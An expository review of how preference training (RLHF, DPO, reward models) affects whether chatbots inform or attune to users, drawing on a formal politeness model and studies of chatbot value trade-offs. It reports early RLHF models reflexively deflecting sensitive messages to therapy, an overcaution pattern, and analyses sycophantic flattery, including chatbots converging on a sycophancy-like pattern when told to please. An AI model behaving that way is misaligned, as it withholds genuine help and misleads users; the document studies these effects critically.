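# Helpfulness and social attunement in instruction-tuned language models

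## How chatbots are trained to be helpful, and what a socially attuned reply is

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developers train it further to answer the people who write to it, and much of this training uses examples and ratings of helpful answers. Several researchers suspect that, as a side effect, the training may favour giving facts, advice and steps over listening, acknowledging or asking questions. This is plausible, but it treats several possible problems as one, and some of what developers do works against the suspected effect.

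### From predicting text to answering people

Training starts with next-word prediction. Developers run the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be only part of a word.) The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B produced "George W. Bush" and then kept going, with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model (one that has gone through the later stages of training), gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

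The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next word, but now from users' messages paired with good replies, and developers usually count its errors only on the replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT dataset. Datasets have since grown, and Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them generated by other language models.

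Imitation gives a model one acceptable reply at a time, without showing which of two replies is better. Preference optimisation adds that comparison. Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test again. I feel so stupid." Reply A gives five tips: book a mock test, go over the examiner's notes, practise the manoeuvre that went wrong, drive the local routes, and sleep well the night before. Reply B is "That's a horrible feeling, especially when you've been through it before. Do you want to tell me what happened?" Reply C is "That examiner was unfair. You obviously drive well enough to pass."

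Raters choose between replies like these, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to put out a single score for a message and a reply. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31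 if the rater picks B, so training changes the scores more when the rater makes the less likely choice. Ouyang and colleagues gathered comparisons in bulk by having labellers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt and splitting each ranking into pairs.

Nothing in this arithmetic favours tips over sympathy. If raters mostly chose B, B would get the higher score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes PPO's central feature, a limit on the size of each step. The algorithm compares the probability of a choice under the new model with its probability under the old one, and once the ratio has left a narrow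 band around 1, moving it further out does not improve the training objective any further. Developers usually also add a penalty that grows as the model's replies drift from those of the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation, in which replies keep scoring better while people would find them worse. This is always a risk because the reward model only approximates human judgement.

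*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO scores each reply by taking the ratio of its current probability to its probability before this training began, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. It puts these scores into the comparison formula above and trains the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under that formula. In effect, each pair makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the strongest adjustments where the model still ranks the two in the wrong order. If raters picked A over B, the model becomes more likely to give replies like A when someone says they failed a test.

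Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, the answer to a mathematics problem. No program can check in the same way whether a disappointed driver felt heard, so for such replies developers still rely on ratings from people or other models. Much therefore depends on who compares the replies and how.

InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged replies to messages that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that a labeller could misread what the user had wanted. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. The workers' choices matched those of the company's own researchers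 only about 63% of the time. Timing may matter too, because each episode in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ended after a single reply, so a question like the one in B was scored before anybody had answered it.

On the other hand, Lambert credits SFT with getting a model to answer reliably and RLHF with making its answers warm and engaging. He imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction and then suggests one quick run-through. His claim is a practitioner's judgement, illustrated with an example rather than measured. But chatbots often sound kind, which would need explaining if preference training simply removed kindness.

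### Informative, attuned and sycophantic replies

Reply A is informative, meaning it mainly supplies facts, explanations, advice or steps. Reply B is socially attuned, meaning it fits the person's feelings, relationships and present need. The driver has described a feeling without asking for anything, so B acknowledges the feeling and tries to find out what would help. Reply C is sycophantic. It sacrifices truth to comfort the driver with flattery, since the driver's message contains nothing about how the examiner behaved. It may also harm the driver's interests, because a person who blames the examiner has less reason to practise. C may still be the warmest of the three, if warmth means language that signals care and good intent, because a reply can be warm without being socially attuned.

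Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sort the language of support into ten tactics: emotional expression, empowerment (telling people that they are capable), validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (helping someone to see the situation differently), self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. Reply A consists of advice, and B of validation and a question. C is harder to classify, because blaming the examiner works much like one of their examples of reappraisal, "that was out of your control". Whether such a reply is an honest reappraisal or flattery depends on whether there are any grounds for it, which the wording alone doesn't show.

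For a similar reason, no tactic is attuned in every case. If the driver had instead written, "Failed again, retest is on Thursday, and I keep stalling at roundabouts. What should I practise?", a list of tips on clutch control would be the attuned reply, and an invitation to talk about the feeling would get in the way. Even with the original message, some people would want the tips, and might welcome them more after a sentence of acknowledgement. A test will therefore score some replies wrongly if it counts all advice as a failure of empathy or gives credit for every sympathetic phrase.

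### Three claims about what training does

Three claims often get merged in this debate, and they need different evidence.

The most drastic claim is that training removes social skill, leaving the tuned model worse at inferring what people believe, feel and want, and what a situation calls for. On this view, the driver gets tips because the model no longer detects the shame in the message. If tuned models scored below their own base models on a fair test of social reasoning, and no change of prompt brought the scores back, that would support the claim. Equal or better scores would count against it, and so would evidence that the relevant information survives inside the model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports some evidence of this kind from experiments with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal activity. Probes for emotion worked as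 well on base models as on instruction-tuned versions. Tuning rearranged the way the models encode emotion but did not create the encoding. This counts against the crudest form of the claim, but it does not settle much about the driver, because a model can encode the fact that a message is sad without that information affecting whether it replies with tips or a question.

A milder claim is that training stops the model from writing attentive replies by default but leaves it able to write them. If an instruction such as "listen first and hold back the advice" restores attentive replies, the tuned model still has the skill. The claim is wrong if no prompt restores them, or if the base model was no more attentive than the tuned one.

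*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) provides a theoretical basis for this second possibility. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it is trained to predict the next word, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. A good listener could then be one of the characters that the Assistant has displaced. Zhou and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2023, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training and that alignment teaches it only which formats to use with people.

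Lambert rejects that hypothesis. After reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, base models write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a suite of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters and critics argue past each other because they define "knowledge" and "capabilities" loosely. In 2022, Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or merely concentrates a model on some of its existing behaviours, and conceded that the question might be ill-defined. They tentatively suggested looking at how reward grows as training moves the model away from its starting point. As long as reward rises in proportion to the square root of that distance (measured as KL divergence, the gap between the original and trained models' probabilities), training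 may only be selecting from existing behaviours. A rougher criterion is enough for the driver's case, where we can say that training did not remove a behaviour if a short instruction brings it back.

The remaining claim, which is compatible with either of the others, is that training replaces attentive replies with formulaic warmth. Such a model would tell the driver that they sound really disappointed and that this is completely understandable, then give the five tips. Someone whose dog had died would get a reply with much the same structure. Developers do aim for warmth. In a post on its *persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically.

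There is good evidence that chatbots follow a formula when replying to people who seek support. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, all responding to Reddit posts seeking support. The models typically opened by paraphrasing the post and validating the feeling, then alternated between advice, information and more paraphrase. A template built from such sequences matched 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% in a held-out sample; where it matched, it covered most of the reply. People's replies varied more. In the first of the two studies, only 1–11% of replies contained a question, depending on the model. Readers still rated those replies as more empathic than replies from people with a background in psychology, with averages of about 4.2 and 3.7 respectively. In longer conversations, skilled supporters change tactics as the conversation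 develops, but *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) reports that models kept repeating the same moves from one turn to the next.

This evidence is not enough to show that tuning replaces social attunement with a formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared tuned models with people, not with their own base models, so the formula could have come from web text rather than tuning. The claim would be supported if tuned models gave more uniform replies than their base models and kept giving the same replies when the person's situation changed. It would be weakened if the base models used an equally rigid template, or if the tuned models' warmth varied sensibly with what people write.

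Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, earlier in their project, many of their RLHF models kept giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. The models recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attributed this problem to their harmlessness data, not their helpfulness data. They had collected the two sets of comparisons separately. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but very little of what a sophisticated reply to a difficult message might be. Deflecting such messages was easy to learn and scored well. Consistent with this explanation, the model's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still within the ordinary range. They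 concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

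## A formal account of the choice between informing and being kind

Bob has baked a bad cake, and he asks Ann, who knows about baking, how it tasted. Ann could hurt him by truthfully saying it was terrible or mislead him by saying it was amazing, but people usually look for something in between. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler, et al., 2020) proposes a mathematical model of how they find it. The model weights informing and being kind separately, which makes it easier to ask whether training a chatbot on a single score has to favour one of them.

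The account belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by inferring why a speaker would choose them. To avoid circularity, the models start with an imaginary listener who takes everything literally.

### From a literal listener to a tactful speaker

The literal listener, L₀, starts with some beliefs about the rating that the cake deserves. On hearing an utterance, L₀ shifts towards the ratings that fit its literal meaning:

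L₀(rating | utterance) ∝ fit(utterance, rating) × P(rating)

The listener's probability for each rating is the fit multiplied by the rating's prior probability, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Yoon and colleagues estimated the fit from the judgements of 51 people and assumed that the listener at first finds every rating equally likely.

The first speaker, S₁, predicts what L₀ will believe and cares about two things. Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that L₀ gives to the true rating. It is zero if the listener becomes certain of the truth, and it falls without limit as the truth comes to seem impossible. Social utility is the rating that L₀ will expect on average, since Bob would rather have baked a better cake. A weight φ (phi), between 0 and 1, sets the balance:

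score = φ × ln L₀(true rating | utterance) + (1 − φ) × expected rating − cost

The cost grows with the number of words. S₁ doesn't always pick the utterance with the highest score, but picks it more often than the others:

S₁(utterance | rating, φ) ∝ exp(α × score)

At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the best option.

Real listeners know that people are sometimes just being nice. The next listener, L₁, therefore infers the rating and the speaker's φ together:

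L₁(rating, φ | utterance) ∝ S₁(utterance | rating, φ) × P(rating) × P(φ)

That is, L₁ computes which combinations of cake and speaker would have made these words likely. "Amazing" could come from a superb cake or a very kind speaker, but "terrible" almost certainly comes from a bad cake and a blunt speaker.

The last speaker, S₂, knows that L₁ is drawing such conclusions, and adds a third goal. Presentational utility is the logarithm of the probability that L₁ gives to the φ that the speaker would like to be seen as having:

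score = w₁ × ln L₁(true rating | utterance) + w₂ × expected rating under L₁ + w₃ × ln L₁(chosen φ | utterance) − cost

S₂ then chooses what to say by the same exponential rule as S₁. A speaker who wants to look kind will overpraise, and one who wants to look honest will say "terrible", because a listener could not attribute that word to kindness. In the model, only a speaker who wants to look both honest and kind gains much from an indirect phrase such as "not terrible".

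### The cake, with numbers

The following numbers are illustrative. The cake deserves 1 star out of 5. "Terrible" makes the literal listener believe in 1 or 2 stars with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. "Not amazing" gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for 1 to 4 stars, and "good" gives 0.02, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.08 for 1 to 5. The expected ratings are then:

- "terrible": 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2
- "not amazing": 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2
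- "good": 0.02 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.08 × 5 = 3.82

The logarithms of the probabilities for the true rating are −0.223, −1.204 and −3.912. Leaving out the cost of words, the first speaker's scores are:

| Utterance | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.45 | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × 1.2 = **0.06** | 0.45 × (−0.223) + 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.56 | 0.3 × (−0.223) + 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.77 |
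| "Not amazing" | 0.8 × (−1.204) + 0.2 × 2.2 = −0.52 | 0.45 × (−1.204) + 0.55 × 2.2 = **0.67** | 0.3 × (−1.204) + 0.7 × 2.2 = 1.18 |
| "Good" | 0.8 × (−3.912) + 0.2 × 3.82 = −2.37 | 0.45 × (−3.912) + 0.55 × 3.82 = 0.34 | 0.3 × (−3.912) + 0.7 × 3.82 = **1.50** |

The speaker chooses "terrible" when φ is above about 0.50, "good" when it is below about 0.37, and "not amazing" in between. If the penalty for the extra word were above about 0.18, the speaker would not choose "not amazing" at any φ, so a speaker with only these two goals has little reason to be indirect.

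With the same numbers, suppose that Bob, the second listener, initially finds all five ratings equally likely and all three values of φ equally likely, and that α is 1. Taken literally, "good" leaves a 2% chance that the cake deserved 1 star, but the chance rises to about 9% once Bob allows for kindness. Hearing "terrible" raises his probability that Ann is the blunt speaker (φ = 0.8) from 33% to 45%, while "good" lowers it to 29%. "Not amazing" only moves it to 35%, so he learns hardly anything about how kind she is.

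### What people chose

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people recruited online. Each read 12 scenarios in which someone asked a speaker for an opinion on something, such as a poem, that deserved between zero and three hearts. The speaker wanted to give accurate feedback, make the listener feel good, or do both. Participants predicted what the speaker would say by choosing "was" or "wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

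When the work was bad, speakers with both goals used more negation than speakers with either goal alone. The difference was large compared with purely informative speakers but smaller compared with purely kind ones, where its credible interval came close to zero.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, who later fitted the same model to chatbots in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (2025), illustrate this finding with "not amazing", but people favoured "not terrible" and "not bad" for the worst work. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues had found the same mismatch in an earlier study with a five-point scale, *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (2017). Their model predicted "It wasn't amazing", but participants chose "It wasn't terrible". Listeners in a pilot took both phrases to mean about two hearts out of five. Only "not amazing" is literally true of a terrible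 poem, yet people who wanted to be both honest and kind seem to have chosen "not terrible" and trusted the listener not to take it literally.

The full model explained 97% of the variance in the 2020 data. That figure alone means little, because a version without social utility reached 96%, and the many options that almost nobody chose inflate such figures. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared the versions with Bayes factors, which penalise a model for being flexible enough to fit anything. The full model did at least 50,000 times better than the next best, and only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad". These are the weights that fitted people's choices best:

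| Speaker's goal | Informational | Social | Presentational | φ the speaker wants to project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

When speakers aimed to be kind as well as honest, the informational weight did not change. The social weight rose only to 0.11, and the φ that speakers wanted to project fell from 0.49 to 0.36. This suggests that much of tact consists of showing that one cares. But the weights are hard to compare across columns, because one utility is measured in log probability and another in hearts. In the cake example, if each star counted for two units of good feeling, Ann would need a φ above 0.67, rather than 0.50, to say "terrible".

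The experiment also restricted people to eight phrases. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) let people and chatbots answer the same scenarios in their own words. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 evaluated the work with an adjective in this way, and only 35 of those used negation. The trade-off may well be general, but people rarely handle it with negated phrases like "not terrible".

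More importantly for chatbots, social utility is narrower than attunement. Suppose Ann answers, "Which recipe did you use?" A literal listener learns nothing about the rating, keeps a 20% probability on each of the five ratings, and expects 3 stars. At φ = 0.45 the question scores 0.45 × (−1.609) + 0.55 × 3 = 0.93, more than any of the three verdicts. A less literal Bob might notice the dodge. But the question scores well because it leaves him hopeful, and the model has no term for finding out what he needs or for the good that information may do him later. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a social utility that included later benefits could explain why informing people is often kind. The basic sum of informing and pleasing remains in use, for instance in *The alignment model of indirect communication* (2025).

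### One score for people with different needs

Participants in these experiments knew the speaker's goal, whereas a chatbot in training gets only a score. This difference suggests an argument that training suppresses attunement. The right weight φ depends on what a person needs, but raters judge a single turn, and the reward model assigns one number to each pair of message and reply. That number must therefore reflect a single φ for everyone who might have sent the message, so the chatbot learns to answer them all alike.

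The driver who had failed again could get reply A, the five tips, or reply B, the acknowledgement with a question. Suppose, again for illustration, that A is 4 units better on information and B is 4 units better on the social side. A driver then prefers A by 4φ − 4(1 − φ) = 8φ − 4. Suppose also that 70% of the people who send this message lean towards advice, with φ = 0.625, so they prefer A by 1 unit. The other 30% badly want somebody to listen, with φ = 0.125, so they prefer B by 3 units.

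The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, slightly in favour of B. Using the average φ, 0.475, gives the same answer because the formula is linear in φ.

The reward model, however, is trained on which response raters choose, not on how strongly they prefer it. If the raters have the same mix of needs as the drivers, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group 5%. Overall, A wins 52.6% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A 0.10 higher than B, as if everyone had a φ of 0.51, and training then pushes the chatbot towards giving everyone tips, even though B would do more good on average.

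Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove a general version of this for normally distributed differences between replies. Standard reward modelling recovers a re-weighted average that discounts people with strong preferences. In the example, somebody who prefers B by 3 already picks it 95% of the time, so doubling the strength of that preference would hardly change the data. A reward model therefore learns only roughly the average weight.

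In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps the majority slightly and harms the minority a great deal. If raters had given numerical scores, ordinary regression would have recovered the true average. Comparisons recover the same ranking if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every reply. The driver example doesn't meet that condition, because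 the value of a reply made up entirely of tips changes more with φ than the value of a mixed one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as representing a "mythical user". They show that RLHF and DPO can fall far short of the best achievable average utility, and that no method can always close the gap if each user supplies only one comparison. These are worst-case results, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary data. According to Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the average reward across user types is still the best target for a single chatbot that has to serve them all, though finding it requires extra information about the annotators.

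So when the need is hidden, the argument shows that the chatbot will be insensitive to differences between people, but not that it will favour information over sympathy. If most raters had mildly wanted sympathy and a few had desperately wanted tips, the same arithmetic would have suppressed the tips. A bias towards information needs a further cause, such as most raters preferring information. The argument also applies only to the chatbot's default reply, not to what it is able to write.

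### When the conversation reveals the need

A reward model scores a reply together with the conversation before it, so it can score A higher after one message and B higher after another. Nearly all drivers who also ask what to practise want advice, while nearly all who write, "Please don't give me tips, I just need to tell someone," want B. With these groups separated, raters in the example would pick A 73% of the time after the first message and B 95% of the time after the second. One reward model can learn both preferences, and the average φ no longer matters.

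Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of replies whose ranking reverses with the context. For example, one essay on pineapple pizza is better for a nutrition class and the other for a business competition. Without the context, models agreed with the labels about half the time, because each pair was labeled both ways. Eight models that had not trained on these data reached 68–93% agreement when given a sentence stating what mattered, and 63–81% when given a description of the situation. A reward model with only 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such pairs, reached 98.5% with the sentence and 96.2% with the description.

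The single score is therefore no obstacle in principle, but some models' scores depended too little on the context. When Pitis and colleagues specified that they wanted bad answers, one reward model's scores still matched people's ordinary preferences in 72% of a set of real chatbot comparisons, compared with 77% without the instruction. A driver's need is also usually less explicit than the contexts in this test, and the lower scores for described situations suggest that this matters.

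The ratings must also reflect the user's need. If raters reward the more informative reply even after a user says "I just need to tell someone", the reward model will learn to do the same. The raters or their instructions would then suppress attunement, even without any averaging. Another option is to change the weights by hand. In a simulation in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), weights that followed the user's need from turn to turn beat fixed equal weights.

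If the driver's message doesn't make the need clear, a better reward model cannot help much on its own, because the chatbot can't tell what the need is either. But the chatbot can ask, as reply B does. Judging a single turn does the most damage in this case, because an advice-seeker could answer, "Just tell me what to practise," and get the tips one turn later. Suppose the same raters, with the same needs, judged B after that exchange, and the delay lowered B's value to advice-seekers by 0.3. Advice-seekers would then prefer A by 0.3 instead of 1, and B would win 58% of comparisons.

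Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that chatbots tend to guess what an ambiguous question means instead of asking because their responses are rated after a single turn. They trained three small models on preferences based on the outcome one exchange later, after simulated users had answered any clarifying questions. They favoured the direct answer in ties, to discourage needless questions. This improved the match between the models' answers and the ones users wanted by 4–5% compared with standard preference labels. The ambiguities were factual, such as which sport somebody meant by "football", so it is uncertain whether judging responses a turn later would help as much with questions about how somebody feels.

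## Measuring the balance in language models, with and without reasoning

The model of polite speech predicts what people will say from the weights they give to informing, pleasing and making the right impression. Researchers can also use it in reverse, to estimate a speaker's weights from enough of their choices. Murthy and colleagues did this to find out how chatbots balance information against kindness, and whether reasoning or further training changes that balance.

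### From choices to weights

The one-star cake shows how the estimate works. Take the simpler speaker, S₁, who cares only about informing and pleasing. With the same illustrative numbers as before and α = 1, the model predicts these choices:

| Speaker | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.8 | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| φ = 0.45 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| φ = 0.3 | 22% | 33% | 45% |

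Suppose that in ten answers, a chatbot says "terrible" six times, "not amazing" three times and "good" once. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of the ten choices gives about 0.000105 for φ = 0.8, 0.000025 for φ = 0.45 and 0.000002 for φ = 0.3. If all three values seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability is now about 80% for φ = 0.8 and about 1% for φ = 0.3.

Murthy and colleagues applied the same rule to the fuller speaker, S₂. They estimated its three weights, the projected φ and α together. With every combination equally likely at the start,

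P(weights, φ, α | choices) ∝ the product, over all choices, of S₂(utterance | rating, weights, φ, α)

The scenes and the eight phrases came from the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, but the chatbot saw the speaker's real opinion as a rating of 1 to 5 stars instead of in hearts. Each scene had three framings. In the third person, the question was what the speaker would say, which resembles the work of an LLM judge. In the first person, a user who had tasted the cake asked, "What should I say?", as people ask an assistant. In the second person, the chatbot itself had supposedly tasted the cake and had to answer the baker.

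In separate questions, the researchers asked each chatbot whether a speaker with a given opinion thought the cake was "good", "not bad" and so on, and used its answers as the literal meanings in the model. They also dropped the penalty for extra words, since a chatbot answers by picking a letter, and picking the one for "not amazing" takes no more effort than picking the one for "bad". The fitted model predicted held-out choices with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. Beating random weights is a fairly easy test, and the method assumes that S₂ describes a chatbot reasonably well.

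### Reasoning models and the projected balance

A reasoning model writes out intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before it answers. Developers let customers set how much of this text a model may produce. Murthy and colleagues compared models from three companies with no reasoning, low effort and medium effort:

| Company | No reasoning | Low and medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
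| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | o4-mini |

When the models had no instruction about goals, the projected φ was 0.228 higher at low effort and 0.211 higher at medium effort, a large shift on a scale from 0 to 1. The reasoning models chose words that would make a speaker look more concerned with accuracy and less with feelings.

The weights in S₂'s own score changed less consistently. Claude's informational weight rose and its social weight fell. OpenAI's informational weight also rose, but the change in its social weight was not significant (p = 0.06). For Gemini, none of the three weights changed significantly.

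The models in the two columns differ in much more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out later than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was trained separately, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Only the comparison between low and medium effort holds the model fixed, and φ did not change significantly there (p = 0.63). The rise of about 0.2 could therefore come from reasoning or from anything else the companies changed between models.

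Murthy and colleagues also told the chatbots to aim for accurate feedback, making the person feel good, or both. People given these goals had projected a φ of 0.49, 0.37 and 0.36, respectively. The chatbots' projected φ moved in the same directions but much further, rising when they were told to inform and falling when they were told to please. With both goals, they projected a more balanced mixture than by default. Across the three goals, the chatbots' informational weights followed a pattern similar to people's, but their social and presentational weights did not.

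In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, a plain-language account of the work, Murthy and Qian (2025) treat this responsiveness as a weakness because a short prompt can make a chatbot abandon one value for another. The responsiveness is also weak evidence against the claim that training removes social skill. An instruction is enough to bring out kinder choices, but picking "amazing" when told to make somebody feel good takes very little social skill.

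### A pattern that may be sycophancy

When told to please, the models of all three companies converged on a low projected φ, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy. Taken literally, these values describe a speaker who cares a lot about looking kind but little about the truth or the listener's feelings. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and low reasoning effort. The models showed no such marked jump when told to inform, or to both inform and please, so the researchers suggest that the reasoning text may reinforce some goals more than others.

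But the low social weight, like the human weights, is hard to interpret because the utilities have different units. Suppose Ann wants to look like the speaker with φ = 0.3. In the cake example, saying "good" instead of "terrible" raises the rating that Bob expects by about 2.4 stars. It raises the probability he gives to φ = 0.3 only from 24% to 37%, which adds 0.42 to the presentational score. A social weight of 0.1 therefore adds slightly more to the utility of saying "good" (0.24) than a presentational weight of 0.5 does (0.21). So a speaker with a low social weight may still choose words largely for the sake of the listener's feelings.

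The chatbots were also following instructions, whereas sycophancy is a problem mainly when it is unprompted. Murthy and colleagues propose applying the method to models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. That would show whether the pattern is specific to sycophancy or appears in any speaker who puts kindness first.

### What further training changed

The second half of the study tracked the weights through training. Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in eight runs, one for each combination of model, dataset and preference optimisation method. Each run started with a round of SFT on the preferred replies in a dataset, followed by one pass of preference optimisation on the same dataset, with either DPO or PPO. The dataset was either UltraFeedback, a synthetic set that favours following instructions and telling the truth,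 or HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of preference optimisation. Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight, and training on HH-RLHF to a higher social weight, most visibly with DPO. But the starting model mattered more than the dataset or method. Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama throughout, and the data changed how each model's weights developed without making the two models converge.

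DPO and PPO gave mostly similar results, except for φ. With PPO, φ was about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset. With DPO, Qwen's φ approached 1 on both datasets, while Llama's stayed more balanced but still leaned towards information. The similarity in the other results may be partly an artefact, because the reward model used for PPO had been trained on parts of both datasets.

A φ of 0.7 or more is well above the 0.49 of people who were trying to inform, but part of the gap comes from the change of scale. People rated on a range of three hearts and the chatbots on a range of four stars, and the wider range gives pleasing more influence in the formula. If both scales run from equally bad to equally good work, a φ of 0.49 in hearts corresponds to about 0.56 in stars. There is also no human default to compare with, because Yoon and colleagues always gave people a goal.

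The main limitation of the runs as a test of the suspicion about helpfulness training is that they began with models whose developers had already instruction-tuned them. Murthy and colleagues call Qwen and Llama "base models", but the "Instruct" in their names refers to this earlier tuning. The runs cannot show what it did. It may already have pushed Qwen towards information, and the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama may come from it rather than from pretraining.

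### Comparing base models with tuned ones

Zhao and Hawkins gave the multiple-choice version of these scenes to true base models as well as chatbots. They compared each model's default answers, with no stated goal, to its answers when told either to inform or to be kind. A correlation near 1 between the default answers and those given under one of these goals means the model behaves by default much as it does under that goal.

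| Model | Base: informative | Base: kind | Tuned: informative | Tuned: kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

If instruction tuning made models favour information, the informative correlation should rise relative to the kind correlation after tuning. This happens only for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap stays about the same for Qwen and moves the opposite way for the other two models. These correlations are crude, and the smallest models could hardly do the task, but the table shows no sign of a general shift towards information.

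After tuning, the models' choices correlated more strongly with human answers in all four pairs, though for Qwen the correlation rose only from 0.65 to 0.66. Seven of the 11 models that Zhao and Hawkins tested behaved by default most like a speaker with both goals, and the other four were closest to the informative speaker. GPT-4o was an extreme case, with a correlation of 0.99 between its default and informative answers.

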